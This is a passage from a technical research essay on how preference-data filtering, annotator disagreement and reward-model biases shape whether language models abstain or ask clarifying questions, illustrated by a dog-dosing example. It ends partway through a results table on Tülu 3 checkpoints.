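No experiment has applied RIP to a labelled set of unanswerable questions, so its overall effect on them has to be inferred. The closest evidence is about refusals. Yu, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 and the large Llama model respond three times to each prompt, and counted the prompt as unsafe if any response declined for safety reasons. Filtering reduced the unsafe share from 12.27% to 0.00%. The length condition alone reduced it to 0.02%, while the limit on the reward gap reduced it only to 8.07%. They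 explain that rejected responses to unsafe prompts tend to be short and score poorly. A bare "I don't know" is also short, so if the reward model scores it poorly, RIP should remove the prompt just as reliably. A longer abstention that gives the dose formula and works through an example could pass.

### Later uses of RIP

Later projects at Meta, involving several of the same researchers, have reused parts of RIP. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on WildChat users' follow-up messages. When a user asked for a change or clarified the request, a model rewrote its earlier response. The rewrite became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. They kept RIP's minimum length of 1,878 but set new limits for the two reward conditions because they used a different reward model. They also discarded rewrites that scored below the original.

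With this filtering, training raised the model's scores by 23.4 points on a test built from users' conversations and by 17.7 points on standard tests. Without it, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3 points. The comparison didn't separate how much of the difference came from RIP and how much from discarding bad rewrites, and it didn't measure abstention.

The length condition might keep this method from discouraging abstention. If the model asks what the dog weighs and the owner replies "10 kg", a classifier could mistake the reply for a complaint about the first response. The rewrite would then give the dose and become the chosen response, with the question as the rejected one. Training on this pair would discourage the model from asking, even though the question got the information it needed. RIP would delete the pair because the rejected response is short.

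RIP also affects prompts that models write. Yu, Yuan and colleagues had Llama write new prompts based on examples from WildChat, then applied the conditions on the rejected response's reward and length. Only 34% of the original WildChat prompts met these conditions, compared with 81% of the new prompts based on unfiltered examples and 94% of those based on examples that RIP had already filtered. Model-written prompts evidently produce far fewer short or low-scoring responses than users' prompts. This is consistent with the idea that models write tidier questions than users, although it doesn't show how many of either kind lacked an answer.

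In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) repeated this process with a stricter selection. They took about 4,000 WildChat prompts that had passed RIP, gave a model two at a time as examples, had it write 32 new prompts, and kept only the one whose worst response scored highest. RIP may remove a vague prompt from the examples, and if the model writes a similar one, a clearer prompt will probably score higher and be kept instead.

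### Removing pairs on which annotators disagree

Developers often discard pairs of responses when human annotators disagree about which is better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that treating disagreement as noise assumes there is one correct label. That assumption can fail for the dog question. One annotator may prefer a response that asks for the dog's weight, while another may prefer one that gives a typical dose, and both can have reasonable ideas of what is helpful.

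NVIDIA used this kind of filter for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators scored the response. NVIDIA then kept the three scores that agreed best. If those still differed by more than 2 points for either response to a prompt, it dropped the prompt and both responses. This removed about 10% of the samples. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding.

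For a later version, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare the two responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators could not choose a tie. The developers again kept the three closest ratings. They dropped the 10% of tasks whose three ratings spanned more than 2 points, then excluded a further 22% from training because the average rounded to zero.

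Together, these rules require the three remaining annotators to agree on which response is better. If they disagree, at least one rating is −1 or lower and at least one is 1 or higher. Such ratings span no more than 2 points only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then $\pm 1/3$, which rounds to zero, so the developers exclude the pair.

This requirement can strengthen a majority preference. Suppose three annotators judge a pair independently, and each has a probability $p$ of preferring the response that asks for the dog's weight. The pair survives with probability

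$$p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

If $p$ is 0.4, only 28% of such pairs survive, and the request for the weight is chosen in 23% of them. A simple majority vote would keep every pair, and the request would be chosen in 35%. The filter removes most of these questions and makes the remaining pairs more one-sided. If $p$ were 0.6, the filter would favour asking by the same amount. More pairs would survive in practice, because real annotators can be less evenly divided and, with extra annotators, developers can discard a dissenting rating.

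Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept these rules for a larger dataset of 40,476 samples. They say they dropped samples with large disagreements because the task was "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something important. The filter was therefore meant partly to remove subjective tasks, but they do not report how many of the deleted prompts were subjective.

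Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, and one such vote was enough to delete the sample. If both responses guessed the dog's dose, a careful annotator could reasonably do this. Deleting the sample would remove an unanswerable question from the dataset, but also two wrong responses. Keeping the prompt would help more if a developer replaced one of the responses with a request for the dog's weight.

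In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined what annotators disagreed about. They obtained individual annotators' labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the samples that HelpSteer2's developers had removed. Annotators disagreed on which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then sorted small samples of these disagreements by cause, by hand, and often assigned several causes to a pair.

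| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Declining because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a server, while the other imitated the server's command line. This shows how unclear intent can lead to disagreement, but neither response asked the user to clarify. In the last category, one response said it could not evaluate a sum written partly in words and odd symbols, while the other offered an interpretation.

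A disagreement over response length can also involve an unanswerable question. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made the better gift, one response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depended on the recipient's preference. The researchers classified the disagreement under length, although the question was also subjective.

These figures do not establish that disagreement filters remove a disproportionate share of unanswerable questions, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many prompts were underspecified among pairs where annotators agreed. If the 22% also holds for the 10% of samples that HelpSteer2's filter removed, underspecification contributed to the loss of about 2% of the dataset. Some of those prompts would have had an acceptable answer.

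### Removing questions that appear in tests

Developers also remove training data that overlaps with the tests they plan to report results on, because a model could otherwise score well by remembering the questions. For example, Yu, Yuan and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval 2 from the data they used to decide when to stop training. This practice can remove unanswerable questions, since the datasets that contain them often serve as tests.

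UltraFeedback takes 811 prompts from TruthfulQA, and a developer would have to remove them to test a model fairly on TruthfulQA. This would remove few unanswerable questions, since most of these prompts have a correct answer. FalseQA is less of a problem because UltraFeedback uses only its training set. The risk is larger for a developer who has no separate training questions and must choose whether to use a collection to measure abstention or to teach it.

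### Questions without an answer key

RLVR requires answers that a program can check, so the method itself filters out questions without them. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues started with s1k, a published set of 1,000 hard reasoning questions, and kept the 893 whose answers a program could easily check. They then told a model to write new questions, each with an answer that was a "single, unambiguous" value or something equally easy to verify, such as yes or no.

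They tested two filters in addition to the instruction because, they explain, even the strongest models write some prompts that are not "well-defined and answerable". The filters were meant to remove these and other unsuitable questions, and both had a model attempt each question several times. The first, self-consistency, dropped a question if the most common answer got less than half of the votes. The second, answer-consistency, dropped it if the most common answer differed from the one the model had given when writing the question.

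| Filter | Questions kept | Average score on four mathematics and science tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| Self-consistency | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 |

Suppose the model bases a question on a 10 kg dog and gives the answer as 50 mg, but leaves the weight out of the question. Other attempts to answer it would have to use an assumed weight. If they mostly give 150 mg, or don't agree on an answer, at least one of the filters should remove the question. If most of them also use 10 kg, the question passes both filters with 50 mg as its correct answer. Training would then reward the model for guessing 10 kg.

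This is the clearest documented case of developers removing questions because they may have no answer. The answer-consistency filter removed 2,074 of the 5,000 questions, but it is unknown how many of these were unanswerable, because some had a wrong answer key and others were too hard. Filters based on agreement can also remove questions whose answers a model doesn't know, since its guesses about an obscure birthplace, for example, will often differ.

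### Why failed questions teach nothing

Even if an unanswerable question remains in the training set, RLVR may learn nothing from it. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues used a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at each question. If attempt $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

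Here $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation, and programs usually add a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then has no effect on the model, apart from any penalty for drifting from the starting model.

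The dog question has this result with an ordinary answer key, because asking for the dog's weight gets the same reward of 0 as giving any dose, so the model doesn't learn to do either.

A developer could write a check that gives a reward of 1 for asking. The effect would be strong if the model asked in one of eight attempts. The mean reward would be 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that attempt would have an advantage of 2.65, while each guess would have −0.38. But this can happen only if the model asks at least once. If it abstains with probability $a$ on each attempt, the probability of at least one abstention is $1-(1-a)^G$:

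| Probability of abstaining per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% |

A model that already abstains fairly often can thus learn from most groups, while one that rarely abstains will usually get no signal. So if preference tuning has almost eliminated abstention, adding suitable questions and checks at the RLVR stage may have little immediate effect.

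Zero advantage also gives developers a reason to filter by pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A question that the model always fails uses computing time without changing the model. Dropping such questions before training saves that time, but the model then has no later chance to succeed on them. With a 1% chance of abstaining and eight attempts per question, this filter would remove about 92% of unanswerable questions, even if the check rewarded abstention. If the questions stayed and each one came up 40 times, with eight attempts each time, as in the experiments with GRPO above, the model would abstain at least once on 96% of them. This assumes that the 1% rate stays constant, but training on other questions could lower it if only answering earns a reward.

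### How the filters affect different questions

The filters affect some kinds of unanswerable question more than others. In the table, "documented" means developers stated the aim or gave examples of removed prompts, and "inferred" means the removal follows only from how a filter works.

| Kind of question | Filters most likely to remove it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model's abilities, such as translating audio | Writing rules, keyword lists | Documented |
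| Underspecified intent | RIP | Documented by examples |
| Subjective | Disagreement filters, answer keys | Documented as an aim |
| Underspecified context | RIP, disagreement filters, answer keys | Inferred, except that *CoT-Self-Instruct* aims to remove ill-defined questions |
| Answer unknown | Answer keys | Inferred |
| Beyond the model's knowledge | Consistency and pass-rate filters | Documented only as the removal of hard questions |
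| False premise | RIP's length condition | Inferred, and ordinary short questions would go too |
| Stale | None in particular | None |

These filters give little reason to expect a particular shortage of questions with false premises. The question about Orwell is clear, concise and specific, so a model that rates prompts on those qualities would probably rate it highly. Annotators who know the book could also easily agree on the better response. Questions with unclear intent or missing details are more likely to be removed, because they tend to produce the varied responses and disagreements that developers screen for.

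### The case for filtering

There are good reasons to remove bad prompts. A model learns little about what users want from a script fragment with no instruction, and annotators may have no sound basis for choosing between two responses to it. The gains from RIP were large and appeared with two model sizes and with both human and model labels. Hard prompts can also be a poor use of effort. *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that very difficult prompts produced few usable pairs because the model seldom wrote a good enough response. Moderately difficult prompts led to better results even with the same number of pairs.

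Filtering may sometimes make a model more honest. Suppose the chosen response in a preference pair confidently states a minor official's birthplace. If the model lacks this information, training still makes such answers more likely, and the model might learn to make confident claims about other people it has no information about. Removing the question would avoid this, as would keeping it and making "I don't know" the chosen response. The RIP experiments did not measure made-up facts, so they do not show which option works better.

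In the first results table, RIP's reward and length conditions produced nearly all of the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the limit on the reward gap removed another 2,224 prompts but raised the model's scores by only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 points. For HelpSteer2, the best version used the length condition alone. The gap limit is the condition that would delete the dog question when a response asking for her weight scores well above a guess, so leaving it out could preserve some of the most useful examples of abstention with little loss in the other scores.

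Other research is evidence against limiting the gap at all. Kim and colleagues found that pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, and that a mixture often worked best. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues studied the same issue with a reward model they assumed was perfectly accurate. Training on pairs with large gaps consistently worked better, and using only the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat using the full dataset. The advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates.

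The results may conflict because a large gap can have different causes. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, every prompt contained four to six requirements that a program could check, such as a fixed number of exclamation marks. A large gap meant that one response had met many more of them. For a vague WildChat prompt, a large gap might mean only that one response happened to match what the user wanted. The dog question is vague because it lacks a detail, but a large gap in favour of asking for that detail would reflect a real difference in quality.

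Developers can also improve the pairs without deleting any prompts. Yu, Yuan and colleagues kept all 20,000 prompts and used a response at the 25th percentile, instead of the worst of the 64, as the rejected response. This raised the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 40.7 and the WildBench score from 41.5 to 44.5, more than half of RIP's gain on both tests. The AlpacaEval score hardly changed, at 48.2 compared with 48.4, while RIP reached 57.8.

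## How do annotators and reward models judge "I don't know"?

An unanswerable question that remains after filtering can train a model to abstain only if the abstaining response is the chosen one. In most datasets that researchers have examined, annotators choose uncertain responses somewhat less often than direct ones. Reward models trained on such choices tend to score hedged answers lower, even when they are correct. How much this discourages abstention depends largely on whether a reward model can distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

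### What OpenAI told its contractors

OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave contractors for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Under these instructions, being helpful included answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". If an instruction was too confusing, a helpful response would ask for clarification and explain what was confusing. It would also avoid assuming context the user had not given, unless the task implied it.

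The rule about clarification does not clearly cover the question about the dog's prednisone, because the question isn't confusing. The rule about extra context fits better, since a dose of 50 mg is based on a 10 kg dog. But a contractor could reason that the owner meant to ask for a number and prefer the response that gave one.

The instructions were more explicit about false premises. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear." This rule was meant to mark down responses like InstructGPT's reply about eating socks after meditating, which began with the claim that there was no clear answer.

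When OpenAI collected labels for training, it told contractors to put helpfulness first. For most tasks in the same project's final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could still prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, except on high-stakes subjects such as medical advice. The reward model therefore learned from labels that probably favoured direct answers more than labels made under the evaluation instructions would have.

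InstructGPT hedged too much on some questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility (admitting the limits of what one knows). The contractors may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned this preference. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it is right, annotators' preferences do not always work against expressions of uncertainty.

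### What annotators choose

Movva and colleagues measured these preferences in seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content, then subtracted one response's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. It had 32 features per dataset, about four of them active in a typical pair. They gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strong, and it described how the responses differed. Another model checked the description against 300 new pairs.

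To see whether a feature predicted the label, they fitted a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $D$ is 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The change in win rate is the average of

$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma \ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma \ell)$$

so it compares responses with and without the feature while holding length constant. Because the order of the two responses is random, a change of −14 points means that the response with the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other about 57%.

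The table shows only the features in Movva and colleagues' results that are most relevant to abstention. PRISM consists of conversations with 21 models about values and controversial subjects, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset. The Reddit data consists of comparisons between comments written by people, with readers' votes as labels. LMArena is the current name of Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
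|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when the question is unclear | 0 | 13% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
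| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definite answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Tülu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4 | 11% |

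Expressing uncertainty instead of answering lowers a response's win rate in both HH-RLHF and PRISM. The penalty is moderate, since even in HH-RLHF the uncertain response wins about 43% of the time. The 31-point penalty in LMArena is much larger, but it is for refusals. In the strongest examples, one response correctly declined a toxic request and the voter chose the other, which often contained unsafe content. The LMArena penalty is therefore weak evidence of how the same voters would judge "I don't know" as a response to an unanswerable question, such as a request for a dog's weight.

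The results for clarifying questions are mixed. HH-RLHF annotators preferred direct advice to clarifying questions overall, but asking made no difference when the user's question was unclear. In the Tülu 3 data, responses that asked for missing information did slightly better. Reddit readers preferred concise advice that did not ask for clarification by 31 points, but on a separate feature, comments with follow-up questions did 9 points better than comments without them. Readers may have preferred the concise advice for reasons unrelated to clarification.

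In PRISM, annotators disliked responses that refused to take any position on a controversial subject, by 14 points, but they also disliked one-sided responses. For subjective questions, then, annotators seem to favour responses that discuss the alternatives, and Kirichenko and colleagues would often count such responses as abstention.

### Why these preferences are weak evidence about factual questions

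Before the analysis, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, but kept borderline cases. They reasoned that correctness might largely determine the labels on objective questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their filter could also have removed many questions with a false premise or a missing number, such as those about Orwell and the dog's dose. The results mainly cover advice, opinions and conversation, so they are weak evidence about how annotators judge "I don't know" as an answer to a factual question.

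The HH-RLHF feature also combines several behaviours. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest matching feature was described as deflecting the question by "expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". If a model claims to be confused by a simple request for advice, an annotator is right to prefer the other response. The analysis does not separate answerable prompts from unanswerable ones, so annotators may prefer uncertainty on the few prompts where it is appropriate, despite the overall 14-point penalty.

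The features also don't fully explain the labels. In HH-RLHF, they captured only about 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% in LMArena. Their links to the labels are correlations, so annotators may have disliked something else about the uncertain responses.

A reward model can learn a correlation regardless of what caused it. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the annotators may only have wanted a helpful answer when one was possible.

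### Hedging words

In an earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure" and of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatically certain ones.

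Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and annotators chose plain responses 9% more often than emphatically certain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

However, a plain answer can sound certain even if it contains no confident words. In another experiment, the same researchers showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the beginning of an AI system's answer. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. An annotator who prefers a plain guess to a hedged one may therefore be rewarding confidence.

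Avoiding hedged responses can also be a reasonable way to avoid errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. If the same pattern holds within pairs, an annotator who can't check the facts would end up with more correct answers by choosing the unhedged response. Zhou and colleagues' counts and the win rates above don't distinguish a dislike of hedging from a dislike of the errors that come with it.

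Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities, with responses using 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements implies a 99.7% chance that an annotator prefers the plain one. In the training datasets, annotators had chosen hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones. If that means 9 percentage points, they chose the plain response in only about 55% of comparisons.

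The reward model appears to have greatly amplified a mild preference in the labels. The comparison is rough, because the questions about capitals differ from the prompts in the datasets, and there is little reason to hedge about a capital one knows. Still, a small bias in the labels can apparently accompany a large one in the scores.

### Newer reward models

This result extends beyond one old reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the same OpenAssistant model and the model then at the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they compared answers phrased as "The answer is..." with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

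If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the added uncertainty, they argue that the scores of a reward model capable of the task should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A confident right answer should get the highest score and a confident wrong answer the lowest. Instead, all five models significantly favoured wrong answers without a hedge over the same answers with one. Adding uncertainty only to the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one by an average of 22.6%.

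Fein and colleagues could reduce this bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged responses, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to get a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from each new activation $\mathbf{h}$ before the model calculated a score:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

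The change reduced the overall penalty on hedging, but its effect depended on the question. Models still scored direct answers higher where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but now scored hedged answers higher where they had ranked them incorrectly. All five models showed this pattern, and the change did not significantly reduce their accuracy on RewardBench 2. The reward models evidently contained some information about when uncertainty was appropriate, which the general penalty on hedging had obscured.

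Developers sometimes penalise length to stop reward models from favouring long responses, but this could make the models rely even more on expressed confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty would remove hedges, because they add words, and that reward models already treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality. It did not directly test whether the penalty increased this reliance.

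These experiments cover hedged answers, which are only a partial form of abstention. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 50 mg" still gives a dose. The results of Fein and colleagues don't show whether a reply asking for the dog's weight would score higher because it is useful or lower because it contains no answer.

### When annotators have no real preference

Some labels may not reflect any judgement about abstention. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often give an answer because the task requires one, even when they have no real preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including findings that responses change considerably when people are offered an "I don't know" option. A preference task that doesn't allow ties forces annotators to choose even when they don't know which response is better.

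The researchers accept that people can usually make a meaningful choice when one response is clearly better, but they are more concerned about difficult questions of value. In an analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators can also interpret "helpful" differently. One may look for information, and another for emotional support or practical steps. For the dog question, an annotator who values information might choose the formula, while one who wants practical steps might choose "50 mg".

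Purely random choices would weaken a preference for abstention but not reverse it. Suppose annotators choose at random in 30% of pairs and otherwise choose the abstention 90% of the time. It would still win

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.78$$

or 78% of comparisons. A reversal would require a bias in one direction, such as choosing the more confident response whenever the facts are hard to check. Ghafouri and colleagues did find that the inconsistencies in their two datasets were systematic, but they did not measure a bias against abstention.

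### What a reward model can learn from mixed prompts

Even if annotators always judged abstention sensibly, a reward model could learn the wrong lesson from them. The usual training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to the dog question would not change it. Training therefore never directly compares a good abstention on one prompt with a good answer to another. The reward model has to infer from the text of each prompt whether abstaining deserves a high score.

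Consider a simple reward model that adds an amount $b$ to the score of any response that abstains, whatever the prompt. If each pair contains one abstention and one answer of otherwise equal quality, and the abstention wins a share $w$ of the comparisons, the average loss is

$$-w \log \sigma(b) - (1-w)\log\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to $b$ is $\sigma(b) - w$, so the loss is lowest when

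$$b = \log \frac{w}{1-w}$$

which is the log-odds of the win rate.

Now suppose that annotators judge well. They choose the abstention in 90% of pairs with an unanswerable prompt and in 10% of pairs with an answerable one. If 5% of the prompts are unanswerable, the overall win rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14$$

and $b$ is $\log(0.14/0.86)$, or about −1.8. The reward model penalises abstention everywhere, including on the unanswerable prompts where annotators overwhelmingly favoured it.

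A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt could learn to add about 2.2 points for abstaining on unanswerable prompts and subtract 2.2 on answerable ones. It would need few examples to get the signs right. With only ten pairs on unanswerable prompts, abstention has a 99.8% chance of winning a majority. If annotators preferred abstention only 60% of the time, that chance would fall to 63%, and raising it to 97% would take about 100 pairs.

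Real reward models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one flags a fraction $t$ of unanswerable prompts as unanswerable, but also wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of answerable ones. If a share $q$ of the prompts is unanswerable, the share among those it flags is

$$\frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)f}$$

With win rates of 90% and 10%, the reward model will favour abstention on flagged prompts only if this share exceeds one half, which requires

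$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

| Unanswerable share | Overall win rate of abstention | Value of $b$ if the model can't tell prompts apart | Ratio $t/f$ needed to favour abstention on flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | −1.8 | More than 19 |
| 10% | 18% | −1.5 | More than 9 |
| 25% | 30% | −0.8 | More than 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | More than 1 |

A shortage of unanswerable questions therefore matters most when they are hard to recognise. If a reward model flags 95% of unanswerable prompts and only 2% of answerable ones (a ratio of 47.5), most of the prompts it flags are unanswerable even when only 5% of all prompts are. If it flags 70% and 30% (a ratio of 2.3), that is true only when more than 30% of all prompts are unanswerable. The second case is roughly comparable to the upper end of Wagner's results for classifiers on Reddit questions.

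However, the relevant figure is the unanswerable prompts' share of the pairs that contrast an abstention with an answer, not their share of all prompts. It can be much higher if the model writing the responses already abstains mostly when it should. Suppose 5% of prompts are unanswerable, and 20% of these produce such a pair, compared with 2% of answerable prompts. Unanswerable prompts then make up 34% of the contrasting pairs, which would be just enough for the weaker reward model to favour abstention on the prompts it flags.

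The prompt added little on average when Movva and colleagues predicted annotators' choices from embeddings. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the responses alone gave an average score of 0.717, and including information about how the prompt and responses interact raised it to 0.726. The improvement was larger in HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674. Simple predictors evidently learn mostly from the responses, which makes a general penalty on uncertainty likely. A full reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input and can learn more complicated relationships.

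An experiment on refusals suggests that a modest number of labels can be enough for reward models to learn to treat some prompts differently. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs, choosing those in which one response most clearly refused. Their reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. But toxic requests are often easy to recognise from their wording, so reward models may need more examples to learn to recognise a missing detail or a subtle false premise.

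The same reasoning applies to DPO, except that the language model itself has to learn which prompts call for abstention.

### Pairs in which neither response abstains

The calculations above assume that each pair contains one abstention. To see what happens otherwise, let $a_c$ be 1 if the chosen response abstains and 0 if it does not, and define $a_r$ in the same way for the rejected response. The value placed on abstention enters the difference between the scores as

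$$b\,(a_c - a_r)$$

If both responses give the dog's dose, or both ask for her weight, this term is zero and the pair cannot change $b$. Such pairs could still affect how the reward model later scores abstentions, through what it learns from them about formatting or detail.

Such pairs are probably common. If a model asks for the dog's weight with probability $a$, the chance that exactly one of two independent responses asks for it is $2a(1-a)$. That is 9.5% if the model asks 5% of the time and about 2% if it asks 1% of the time, so a thousand unanswerable prompts would provide about 95 or 20 useful pairs, respectively.

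Recent models often answer without asking, even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that clarifying questions were rare and explicit refusals almost absent among the models it tested. Claude models were the most likely to ask. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to underspecified questions (5.7%). Otherwise, they either asked for clarification or answered as though nothing was missing.

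Sampling responses from several models is more likely to produce an abstention alongside an answer than asking one model for varied responses, if at least one of the models abstains. PRISM used 21 models, and its pairs often differ in whether a response engages with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four responses reflecting different values, and those mostly differ in content, such as whether they recommend a luxury or a budget option.

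Developers can also create the contrast deliberately. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) gave annotators several direct answers and clarifying questions for each prompt. Simulated users replied to the clarifying questions, and the label depended on which response led to the answer each user expected. If three owners asked what dose to give dogs weighing 10, 20 and 30 kg, "50 mg" would be the expected answer only for the first, while asking for the weight could lead to the expected answer for all three. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage unnecessary questions. An annotator who doesn't see the later turns has to imagine the benefit of asking, and may judge the question as a failure to answer.

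## What happens to abstention after training?

If preference tuning generally discouraged abstention, a model would abstain less often after it. Checking this requires copies of one model saved at each stage of its training, which commercial laboratories rarely release. The developers of Tülu 3 released theirs, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested them on AbstentionBench. On average, DPO made the models abstain more often.

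### How AbstentionBench measures abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues chose their 20 datasets from a shortlist of 82 and took at most 3,500 questions from each. They also included answerable questions, to catch models that abstain on everything. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. They also report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so the models they tested rarely abstained on answerable questions.

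A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from two other models. It caught 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it called abstentions really were. Together, these figures imply that it mistook about 9% of definite answers for abstentions. If a model's true recall is $R$, the benchmark would therefore report roughly

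$$0.83R + 0.09(1-R) = 0.09 + 0.74R$$

A true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 7. The judge's errors should therefore shrink differences rather than create them, unless it misjudges one model's writing style more often than another's. The judge's input also included a label for whether abstention was appropriate, which could have raised the measured recall of every model.

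### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which have had no tuning. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives averages over the benchmark for two model sizes. Accuracy covers only the answerable questions. The last row shows Meta's own tuned versions of the same base models.

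| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
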